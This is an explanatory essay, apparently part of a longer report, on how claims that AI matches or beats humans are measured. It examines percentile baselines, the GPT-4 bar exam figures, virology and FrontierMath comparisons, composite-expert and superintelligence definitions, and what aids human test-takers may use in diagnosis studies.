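A cut-off near the top of the population is hard to measure, because few of the people who take the test will be above it. If a tester picks *n* people at random, the chance that none of them is above the 99th percentile is 0.99^*n*. The tester therefore needs 299 people to be 95% sure of including at least one person above it. For the 90th percentile, 29 people are enough.

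Finding one such person doesn't establish the cut-off either. In a sample of 1,000, about ten people should be above the 99th percentile, so a tester might use the tenth-best score as the bar. By chance, that score could easily fall anywhere between the 98.3rd and 99.5th percentiles, which means that between about five and 17 of every 1,000 people in the population would score higher.

*Levels of AGI* would require testing 299 or 1,000 people who have the skill, with a different group for each skill. Some skills have fewer than a hundred practitioners worldwide, so the 99th percentile is just the best of them. Anyone who writes "99th percentile" into a definition should first check that somebody has tested, or will test, a few hundred suitable people. Otherwise the 90th percentile is a more honest choice.

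### Levels that measure rarity

Percentiles also squeeze the top of the scale into very little space. The step from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th looks tiny, yet people above the second are ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues propose a logarithmic scale that gives such steps equal room. If a share *p* of the world's population could answer a question correctly, the question's level is

L = −log_B(*p*),

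so that roughly 1 person in B^L succeeds. With a base B of 10, a level 1 question is one that 1 person in 10 can answer, a level 2 question defeats all but 1 in 100, and a level 3 question all but 1 in 1,000. A machine's level on an ability depends on how hard a question it can handle. The attraction is that a developer could place a new benchmark on the scale without hiring people to take it.

The scheme builds on ADeLe, an existing set of 18 scales of mental demand. A language model rates each test question from 0 to 5 on each scale. ADeLe used an assumed base of 10 throughout. To check this assumption, Romero and colleagues collected questions from five sources with known human results, including the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS, the public ICAR reasoning tests, and a reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study.

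No one has given these questions to a sample of the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how such a sample would do. One PISA question asks for a man's walking speed, given the length of his pace and a formula, and 19% of the 15-year-olds surveyed got it right. The researchers gave the model the question, this figure and a description of the students, and asked what percentage of all living people would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and ill health.

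For each type of demand, Romero and colleagues kept the questions where that demand was the main source of difficulty. They then fitted a line through the average estimated difficulty at each ADeLe level and got the base from its slope.

| Type of demand | Fitted base B | Fall in the share of people who succeed, from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 31.95 | About 1,000,000-fold |
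| Attention and scanning | 17.19 | About 87,000-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.70 | About 2,000-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | About 670-fold |
| Forming and learning concepts | 3.17 | About 100-fold |
| Atypicality (how unusual the task is) | 2.99 | About 80-fold |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | About 9-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | About 7-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | About 2.5-fold |

If these bases are even roughly right, "level 5" on the original scales means very different things for different abilities. But some of the fits are poor. The line for atypicality explains only 12% of the variation in the averages, and the one for social cognition slopes the wrong way, probably because there were too few hard questions. The lines also don't start from zero, so a base is a better guide to how quickly questions get harder than to exactly how many people can answer them.

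The larger doubt is about the language models' estimates. Romero and colleagues tested them by giving a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as older people or the pupils of one country, and asking it for the rate of the full sample, which the researchers already knew. The five models did well on ICAR, with average errors of 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points and correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 between their estimates and the true rates. They did worse on TIMSS, with average errors of 12.1 to 16.4 points and correlations of 0.53 to 0.71.

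A lazier method makes a useful comparison. Someone could skip the language model and assume that the full sample does exactly as well as the subgroup. On ICAR this gives an average error of 6.8 points, so the models improved on it. On TIMSS it gives an error of 12.9 points and a correlation of 0.83. Only two of the five models had a smaller error than that, by less than a point, and none had a correlation as high. (The averages for the two methods aren't calculated in quite the same way, so small differences mean little.)

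The errors on TIMSS were also uneven across countries. In a group that included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59. In another group, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, which is no better than guessing. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method gets less reliable with cultural distance, rather than failing at random, and they hope that better models will close the gap. This is about the worst pattern the errors could have for a scale meant to represent the whole world, since most people don't live in countries like England. ICAR was an easier test of the method, because about three-quarters of the people in its main sample lived in the United States. Neither test checks the step that matters, which is extrapolating from a sample to all of humanity.

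The world's population is an odd comparison class. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that it includes babies and people with dementia, so a machine can match it more easily than it can match healthy, educated adults. They reply that the population only fixes the units, much as the size of the Earth once fixed the length of the metre, and that anyone can then place a more select group on the same scale. The reply is fair, but it works only once someone has measured the units. Until then, a forecaster can apply the idea of rarity to people who have taken the test, as in "a problem that 1 entrant in 1,000 solves".

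### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Public exams provide a large comparison group, because thousands of people take them, but a percentile definition must still specify which test-takers to count. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score of 298 out of 400, in the top 10% of test-takers. Newspapers and legal scholars widely repeated the claim.

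OpenAI didn't explain how it arrived at the percentile, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure roughly fits a chart from the February 2019 sitting in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower. Martínez recalculated the percentile for the same GPT-4 score using other groups of test-takers.

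| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The figures in the last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve, took its centre from official averages, and worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York. The last step is easy to follow. By his estimate, 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4's 298. Of the 69% who pass, then, 31 percentage points' worth score lower than GPT-4, and 31 divided by 69 is 45%. (His abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is what his own table shows for a score of 300.)

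So the same 298 points put GPT-4 near the top or slightly below the middle, depending on which candidates it is compared with. Both descriptions are true, but for a claim about lawyers, the people who passed are clearly the better comparison, since those who fail don't become lawyers. Even those who passed are mostly beginners, and Martínez doubts that the exam is a good proxy for what practising lawyers do.

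The overall percentile also combined two different results. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 scored well above the median on multiple choice and near the bottom on essays. The essay mark was uncertain because the lawyers who graded the essays had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners, and they compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers whose marks nobody had published.

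On the multiple-choice half, Martínez reproduced the reported score almost exactly, then showed how much it depended on the prompt. GPT-4 was at the 48th percentile of people who passed when it was given a bare instruction to answer the question, and at the 82nd when it was given worked examples and a more careful prompt. Since a change of prompt moved the percentile by 34 points, a definition that specifies the people in detail but not how testers may prompt the machine leaves room for large differences in the result.

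### Virologists on their own subjects

The Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether an AI can work out what has gone wrong in a virus laboratory, gives different experts different questions. Giving everyone the same questions, as a bar exam does, would be unfair to specialists, whose knowledge is deep and narrow. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, of which 322 survived review and testing. Each virologist in the human baseline then answered only a subset matched to their declared areas of expertise.

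OpenAI's o3 was the highest-scoring model at the time. The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* reports that o3 got 43.8% of the questions right, while the experts averaged 22.1%, and that it outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them. The experts had internet access, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models for science.

The 94% resembles a percentile, but the virologists didn't take the same test, so there is no single ranking of them. Each virologist was compared with o3 on questions in their own subject, and o3 scored higher in 94% of these comparisons. For a milestone about expertise, this design is better than a common test, which would make every virologist look worse by asking about viruses they have never handled, and so make the machine look better by comparison. However, the design relies on the experts to judge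 their own expertise, and a few lucky answers could decide a comparison when the subset of questions is short.

The two averages are less informative than the 94% because they come from different sets of questions. The 43.8% covers the whole test, while the 22.1% covers only the subjects the experts chose. A related test on human pathogens has a similar problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites SecureBio's statement that a score of 31% is above the median of expert biologists, and rightly warns that the biologists answered only subsets in their own fields. A model that scores 35% on the full test therefore hasn't been shown to beat the median biologist on any particular set of questions. Showing that would require scoring the model on each biologist's subset.

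The experts' 22.1% average may reflect severe marking rather than weak expertise. For a group of biology tests with expert baselines, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes questions with 4 to 10 statements, in which respondents had to identify every true one. An expert who judges nine statements out of ten correctly gets such a question wrong. Severe marking lowers everyone's score, so a percentile is fairly robust to it, but a ratio is not. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes current systems as up to 90% better than human experts at helping to fix laboratory experiments. A reader could easily mistake this margin over the experts' score for the 90th percentile. By the same arithmetic, o3's average was 98% higher than the virologists', although o3 beat 94% of them.

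To claim the 99th percentile of virologists in this way, the test's developers would need about 299 virologists to have a good chance of including one in the top 1%. They would also need a suitable set of questions for each virologist.

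## Comparing with composites of experts, teams and humanity

In the Virology Capabilities Test, each virologist answered questions in their own speciality, while the AI had to compete in all of them. Many definitions of AGI extend this to all mental work, so that the AI has to match a tax lawyer on tax and a cardiologist on cardiology. Other definitions compare the AI with people who work together, or with humanity as a whole, and no individual person meets any of these standards.

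### One AI against many specialists

A composite expert is a standard built from the performance of specialists in each task or field. In the invented example below, a cardiologist, a tax lawyer, a bridge engineer and an AI all take the same three tests.

| | Cardiology | Tax law | Bridge design | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Tax lawyer | 30 | 90 | 30 | 50 |
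| Bridge engineer | 30 | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| AI | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Composite expert | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The AI's average across the three fields is 30 points higher than any human's, but in each field a specialist scores higher than the AI. It therefore meets the definition "better than any human across the three fields" but not "better than the best human in each field".

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing down effective plans. When readers disputed this, he explained that he was comparing AI with any one human across many kinds of plan, not with the best human at each kind. He expected the AI's plans to be better than any individual's when averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey, though someone who has spent a career in supermarkets might still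 write a better plan for a supermarket.

The level of a composite expert depends on how finely its author divides the fields, which could go as far as a separate specialist for every question. If different specialists take the cardiology test's parts on heart rhythm, valves and heart failure, the composite's score might rise from 90 to 95 even though nobody has learned anything.

### Composites in benchmarks

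MMLU, a widely used benchmark from 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which collects human scores on AI benchmarks, lists MMLU scores of 34.5% for crowd workers and 89.8% for experts. Only the crowd workers' score was measured. MMLU's developers estimated the expert score. For subjects whose questions came from real exams with known results, they used the mark of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, and for the others they made an educated guess.

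No expert ever scored 89.8% on MMLU. To meet that standard in every subject, one person would have to be among the top 5% of candidates in medicine, law, physics and 54 other subjects. An AI that scores above 89.8% has beaten an estimate of what 57 strong candidates would score between them, which is impressive but doesn't mean it has outscored any expert who took the test.

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and researchers, wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025. Each contributor could presumably answer their own questions, so a composite of them all would score close to 100%, apart from any mistakes in the answer key. The average contributor wrote two or three questions, or about 0.1% of the exam. An AI that scores 50% therefore falls well short of the composite but probably does far better than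 any individual contributor. The original paper reported no score for people who sat the whole exam, so "human level" on it has no measured value.

Researchers have tested specialists both inside and outside their fields on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's list, people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field scored 81.2%. Equally qualified people from other fields scored 21.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The gap is about as wide as the invented one between the cardiologist and the lawyer. However, the benchmark's developers partly created this gap by keeping questions that experts had answered correctly and most outsiders had not.

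OpenAI recruited a second group of PhD-level experts, who scored 69.7% on the same benchmark. A model that scores 75% would beat this composite of scientists but score below the first.

### TED-AI and the Nobel Prize winner

Some forecasters use a composite of the very best experts as a milestone. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI progress, includes "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, which despite its name need only match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group shortened the name to "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" and used "AGI" in this sense in its charts. One trajectory in the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has a similar threshold, but there the AI outperforms "expert humans", who needn't be the top ones.

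The AI Futures Project also describes a more concrete version of TED-AI:

- Someone drops the AI into the present day, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.
- The AI must then be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.
- It doesn't have to do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

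Under the last rule, a system that barely qualified might need about five times the country's total AI computing power to do every job at once. The rule usefully separates skill from quantity, since an AI may be able to do any given job long before there are enough computers for it to do them all.

The short definition and the concrete version use different comparison classes, though. To automate a remote job, an AI has to do the work of the person who holds it, and most remote workers aren't top experts. The top experts' jobs could all fall within the 5% that the AI doesn't have to automate. A system could therefore automate 95% of remote jobs by matching typical workers, and still be worse than the best specialist in every field. People betting on TED-AI should agree beforehand which version decides the bet.

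Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats a definition from an earlier essay, in which such an AI is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.

A Nobel Prize winner is a specialist, so the phrase has two readings. If it means one laureate competing in every field, a prize-winning chemist would also have to write novels and large programs, and an AI could win on breadth alone, as the AI in the invented example does. If it means the best people in each field, the standard is a composite, and a partly imaginary one, because there is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering. Amodei probably means the second, because he expects the AI to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely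 good novels, and be more skilled than the most capable humans in the world at anything a person can do through a computer.

His definition also includes a group, made up of millions of copies that the developer can run, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together, perhaps with some trained for particular tasks. Amodei summarises all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". To convey the danger, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. The Fortune article *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported this under a headline about "the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners".

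A claim about the quality of one copy is separate from a claim about the combined output of all the copies. A tester could compare a single copy with laureates on a set of research problems. The combined output can't be tested this way because there is no country of 50 million laureates to compare it with, and whether so many copies could coordinate well is a question about organisation as much as intelligence. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines "powerful AI" more precisely before judging Anthropic's forecast, so that events could show whether the forecast was right.

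### Should a milestone require what no person can do?

The best argument for a composite standard is that employers hire specialists. A company with a tax problem compares an AI with tax lawyers, and it doesn't matter whether those lawyers can design a bridge. If the AI is worse than specialists in every field, as in the example, each employer has a reason to keep its specialist. It also makes sense to expect more of an AI than of a person, because a person who trains as a cardiologist gives up the years needed to become an engineer, whereas one AI system can run as many copies and work in both professions on the same day.

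The objection to a composite standard is that no human meets it. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as the ability to do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. It acknowledges that no human has this kind of intelligence, which large collections of top experts would have if someone could combine them. Failing to meet such a standard can't show that a machine lacks general intelligence, since every person fails too. Someone who calls this standard "human level" will keep reporting that AI is below human level even when it outperforms nearly everyone at nearly everything.

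A composite milestone can also come too late to serve as a warning. Because AI abilities are uneven, a system that has just caught up with specialists in its weakest field will probably be far ahead in many others, and most of the effects on jobs and security may already have begun.

The objection applies more to the name "human-level AI" than to the standard, because the name suggests something much less demanding. The standard, "matches specialists in every field", is clear, and it is what people need to forecast if they want to know when employers could do without human specialists.

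TED-AI and Amodei's definition both compare the AI with a different specialist in each field and require that specialist to be the best, but a definition could do the first without the second. The employment argument supports only the first, because companies rarely employ the best tax lawyer in the country. A composite of typical specialists would suit a forecast about jobs better, and an AI would reach it sooner. Some employers would accept an AI below that standard. A small firm that can afford only one adviser for all three fields would do better with an AI that averages 80 than with a person who averages 50.

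### How a group reaches its answer

A composite expert is based on the assumption that every question goes to the right specialist and nobody else interferes. Real groups have to divide the work themselves, and the cardiologist, the lawyer and the engineer can illustrate how much their method matters. If their scores are treated as probabilities, each has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly in their own field and a 30% chance in the others, independently of their colleagues.

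| How the group gets its score | Calculation | Group's score | Does an AI that scores 80% win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two members must give the right answer | 0.9 × (1 − 0.7²) + 0.1 × 0.3² | 47% | Yes |
| The specialist answers alone | 0.9 | 90% | No |
| The group gets credit if any member is right | 1 − 0.1 × 0.7² | 95% | No |

Voting gives a worse result than asking the specialist, because the two colleagues who know little about the field often leave the specialist without a majority. The group might not achieve the highest score, 95%, by itself, because its members would have to recognise the right answer whenever one of them had it. A researcher can calculate that score afterwards using the answer key.

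### Adding time and numbers

Ngo's 2023 essay proposes a scale that covers both individuals and groups. A "t-AGI" is a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time t per task. A one-second AGI would beat them at recognising objects in pictures, and a one-hour AGI at sitting exams or diagnosing patients. A one-month AGI would also be better at supervising large projects and writing very large programs.

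The time limit applies only to the people. The AI may take any amount of time, as Ngo confirmed in a discussion below the essay. He also did not specify how many copies of it may run, reasoning that an AI that can do a task can almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power.

To describe machines that exceed individuals, Ngo adds a second number. A "(t,n)-AGI" beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. "Any group" is a demanding condition, since it includes the n people in the world who would do the task best. For a given task, the bar is

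*bar(t, n)* = the best result that any n people could produce together in time *t*.

Even with n equal to 1, this is more than t-AGI requires, because a one-hour AGI has to beat most experts, while a (1 hour, 1)-AGI has to beat the best individual alive. A larger n never lowers the bar, as long as people with nothing to contribute can stay out of the way. How much it raises the bar depends on t. A thousand people can't discuss a question in one second, but in a month they can divide up a large program and write it together.

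A reader objected that t counts only the time spent on the task and ignores the years of learning before it. For example, the physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions he built up over decades. Ngo replied that it is unfair to choose the very questions one expert has been studying, and that original research itself counts as a long task, though he was unsure how much knowledge of this kind never reaches the internet. The objection is stronger for groups, because "any group of n people" includes people who have already spent years on the problem. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing the tasks before recruiting the people and by stating how much preparation counts towards t.

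### What the FrontierMath teams solved

In March 2025, Epoch AI held a 23-problem contest on the FrontierMath benchmark in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It is a rare case in which researchers measured human teams and an AI on the same hard problems.

| | Share solved | Problems (approximate for the teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker teams | 13% | 3 |
| Average team | 19% | 4.4 |
| The AI, o4-mini-medium | 22% | 5 |
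| Stronger teams | 26% | 6 |
| All eight teams pooled | 35% | 8 |

The AI beat the average team by less than one problem, and Epoch AI sensibly describes the two as roughly level. The stronger teams solved one more problem than the AI. The AI solved only problems that at least one team had also solved, so it added nothing to the teams' combined results.

The average understates what a well-chosen team could have done. The contest included sixteen advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and none of the eight teams had specialists in all four fields. Most teams were about half undergraduates and half specialists. Pooling the teams' answers fills the gaps in expertise, but it also gives people several attempts at problems that more than one team was equipped to solve, while the AI had only one attempt. Epoch AI therefore puts human performance in the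 contest at around 20–30%, between the average and the pooled score.

Giving an AI more attempts raises its score too. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 harder problems solved six each and eight between them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* cites evidence that the share of problems a model solves at least once grows with the logarithm of the number of runs. If that holds, going from one run to eight adds three times as much as going from one run to two. A comparison that credits people with every problem solved by any of eight teams should credit the AI with every problem it solves in any of eight runs.

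Human scores on the full benchmark would differ, because the organisers chose problems that needed less background knowledge or suited the participants. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the pooled teams' score to 52%. The same reweighting predicted 37% for the AI, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjusted human scores may be just as inaccurate. Epoch AI nevertheless thought 30–50% was the most informative human baseline. It also considered it very likely that AI was already superhuman on the full benchmark if breadth of knowledge counts, because no individual mathematician knows the frontier of every field it covers.

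The contest also measured division of labour more than collaboration. Each team of four or five people had four and a half hours for 23 problems, or between 47 and 59 minutes of one person's time per problem. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem and a bonus for each field in which they solved something, so a team that wanted a prize could reasonably work on different problems from a team that wanted to solve as many as possible.

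The AI results in this comparison are now out of date. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks. The human results are still useful because similar results are rare. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which treats committees of experts as a separate category, found committee scores for only two of the technical benchmarks on its list. One of those scores measures how often experts agree, and the other is the 35% on FrontierMath. The Lab defines a committee's score as a majority vote or the average of several teams, but the 35% is neither, and the average team scored only 19%. The Lab rightly calls for systematic data on small groups, since a single expert's score isn't the limit of what people can do.

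### Comparing an AI with an existing staff

A forecaster can avoid the problem of pooling by choosing a group that already works together. The AI Futures Project chose the programmers at a company trying to build AGI. Its 2025 model defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that could replace all of them. Using at most 5% of the company's computing power, the AI must let the company progress as fast without human programmers as it would with human programmers and no AI. Under the 2026 wording, the milestone is reached when the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

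Both versions judge the group by what it produces, so nobody has to decide how to combine individual scores. They also state or imply how much AI the company may use, which matters because a single copy of an AI is not a natural comparison for a group of people. But no company is likely to run the experiment. A judge would have to estimate how fast the company would progress without AI, and the company's managers have never had to choose between all their engineers and all their AI.

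In the same model, a "Superhuman AI Researcher" must choose and interpret experiments as well as the company's whole research staff would if every member were as skilled as the best one. This standard is a reasonable input to a calculation of how fast research would go, but nobody can measure the performance of such a staff because it doesn't exist.

### Large organisations and the whole of humanity

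*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparison with a much larger group. At minimum, this group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It is roughly the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. An ASI must reliably outperform such groups on virtually all tasks and work at least ten times faster, so it has about a year for each ten-year problem.

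The paper compares ASI with a group because an AI isn't clearly an individual. One ASI might consist of millions of copies acting at the same time, so comparing it with a single person would raise the question of which copies count. Requiring ASI to outperform large groups avoids that question.

The paper also takes the human group at its best, counting whatever a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. This matters for tasks that don't benefit from extra people. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "World" team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. The best individual may be the relevant comparison in chess, whereas designing a particle accelerator takes a large organisation.

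Other definitions of superintelligence compare the AI with people one at a time. The top grade of the *Levels of AGI* scale requires the AI to be better than every human. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition, describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" more naturally means each person separately, though it could mean everybody together. The table compares these definitions with Ngo's and the AI Futures Project's.

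| Definition of superintelligence | People to beat | Time the people have |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Every individual | Not stated |
| AI Futures Project | The best individual, by twice that person's lead over the median professional | Not stated |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Ten years |
| Ngo | All 8 billion people working together | One year |

An AI could outperform every individual and still fall far short of a large organisation. No single person could design and build a particle accelerator, so an AI that is better than any single person at physics and engineering may not be able to either. But it might soon match a large organisation if many copies of it can work together well. *From AGI to ASI* lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence.

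The groups in the last two rows do very different amounts of work. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the group in *From AGI to ASI* puts 300,000 years of human work into one problem. Ngo's group puts in 8 billion years, about 27,000 times as much. Most of that work would contribute little, since most people know nothing about any given research problem and nobody could coordinate them all. Ngo's group also has only one year, and some problems require a series of slow steps. Which standard is higher therefore depends on the problem and on how well the 8 billion people cooperate.

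The names for these levels also conflict. *From AGI to ASI* uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It says that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between its AGI and its ASI. TED-AI is at least that capable, but the AI Futures Project's charts label it "AGI". One forecast of AGI can therefore refer to a system that another forecaster would call superintelligence.

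### Why these bars are hard to test

Testing an AI against the group in *From AGI to ASI* would mean paying 30,000 experts for ten years. At $100,000 a year each, that would cost $30 billion for one problem, and the definition covers virtually all tasks. A single result would also be weak evidence, because luck can affect how much a research field achieves in a decade.

It would be cheaper to compare an AI with a field's past work. A tester could choose a problem that a large field worked on between 2010 and 2020, and ask an AI to do better in a year. But an AI trained on the field's publications from that decade would already have seen its results. A fair test would need an AI trained only on material from before 2010, which wouldn't be the system people wanted to evaluate.

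The AI Futures Project's standard is even harder to measure against. It expresses ability in standard deviations above the median, as if someone could draw an unlimited number of people from parallel Earths. Its median professional is also hypothetical. This is the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American college admissions test, had trained for the profession. Defining the median this way stops the standard from changing with the size and selectiveness of each profession. If the best human is one in a million, they are about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. An ASI would have to be twice that distance above the best human, or about 14.3 standard deviations above the median. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^45 would be that good, so no real person could be used to calibrate the test.

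Comparing an AI with every individual is more practical, but only in fields with a reliable ranking, such as chess. In other fields, a tester can only recruit some very good people and can't be sure that they include the best. Neither approach covers "essentially all" tasks, because nobody can list them all.

*From AGI to ASI* mentions another definition that needs no human-only baseline. Under this definition, a system counts as superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. A tester could try this on a small scale by checking whether a team of specialists improves an AI's work. The paper rejects the definition, partly because it may set the bar considerably higher and partly because people may wrongly conclude that humans would be obsolete. People would still be needed to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

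An untestable bar does little harm in a paper that discusses how AI might develop after AGI. *From AGI to ASI* says it needs only a clear difference between its two levels, not an exact threshold. Evidence could also be convincing without a controlled test. If an AI solved, within a year, a dozen unrelated problems on which large fields had been stuck for decades, few people would insist on a comparison with 30,000 experts. But that evidence would come after the system existed, and a law that prohibits superintelligence, as the 2025 statement demands, has to take effect earlier. Lawmakers would therefore need a lower threshold that a regulator can measure, such as matching a named group of specialists on a fixed set of tasks.

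## Deciding what tools and AI help the humans may use

A regulator who compares an AI with a named group of specialists still has to decide what the specialists may use. A tax lawyer would get one score from memory, a better one with a legal database, and perhaps a different one again with a chatbot. The main options form a ladder, on which each step adds to the one before:

1. With no aids, the comparison tests what people know and can work out in their heads.
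2. With the ordinary tools of the job, such as reference books, records and specialist software, it tests how well people do the work.
3. With the internet, it also tests how well they find information and judge it.
4. With AI systems of a fixed year, it tests whether a new AI does better than people could already do with an older one.
5. With the latest AI, it tests whether people still add anything to the machine.

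Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same tools that the AI will use. They give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which stops measuring memory once the test-taker can search the internet. Their rule is reasonable for comparing mental abilities, but it can mislead in a forecast about jobs. No hospital would forbid its doctors to consult medical textbooks, and taking the textbooks away from both sides handicaps a doctor far more than a language model, which absorbed much of the books' content during training.

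### How much each aid is worth

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google experiment that compared three levels of assistance. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, they first wrote a list of possible diagnoses unaided. They then revised it using either search engines and standard medical references or AMIE, a Google language model built for diagnosis. When they had AMIE, they could also use the search engines and references.

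| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis at the top | Correct diagnosis in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without aids | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search and references | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with AMIE as well | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

An AI that included the right diagnosis in 40% of its lists would beat these clinicians when they worked unaided but lose to them when they used a search engine. How much a tool helps also depends on how the lists are scored. AMIE made the clinicians' lists more complete, but with it they ranked the right diagnosis first only slightly more often than with search.

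The design slightly overstates the benefit of both kinds of aid, because clinicians always used them on a second attempt, after about seven more minutes with the case, and some would have improved their lists in that time anyway. The AI was also at a disadvantage, since it received only the text of each case while the clinicians also saw images and tables.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In 2025 Microsoft announced that its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases. Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* put this at more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. Fortune (2025) also quoted a claim that the system's clinical reasoning exceeded that of "any individual physician" in many respects.

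*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, turns 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exchanges. In each one, the doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers, and makes up plausible results for tests that the file doesn't mention. Another model grades the diagnosis. MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who objects to expensive tests.

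Microsoft recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They attempted the 56 most recent cases and spent about 12 minutes on each. On average they got 19.9% right, and the best got 41%. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, scored 80% in an economical setting and 85.5% in its most accurate one.

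The physicians had to work without search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues wanted to measure the doctors' own diagnostic ability. They also noted that a search could have turned up the answer, because the original cases are online, and that the AI-generated summaries some search engines now display could have given hints. Those are good reasons for a test of unaided diagnosis, but its result doesn't support a general claim that the AI system is four times better than doctors.

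The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the doctors also had no colleagues, specialists or textbooks to consult. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* added that the journal's cases are extreme and that Microsoft was evaluating its own product. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that bold claims that AI is superior to human doctors rested on research that had not been peer-reviewed. Nori and colleagues had conceded much of this. They called their human score a first-order approximation, noted that generalists would refer many such patients to specialists, and asked whether an AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

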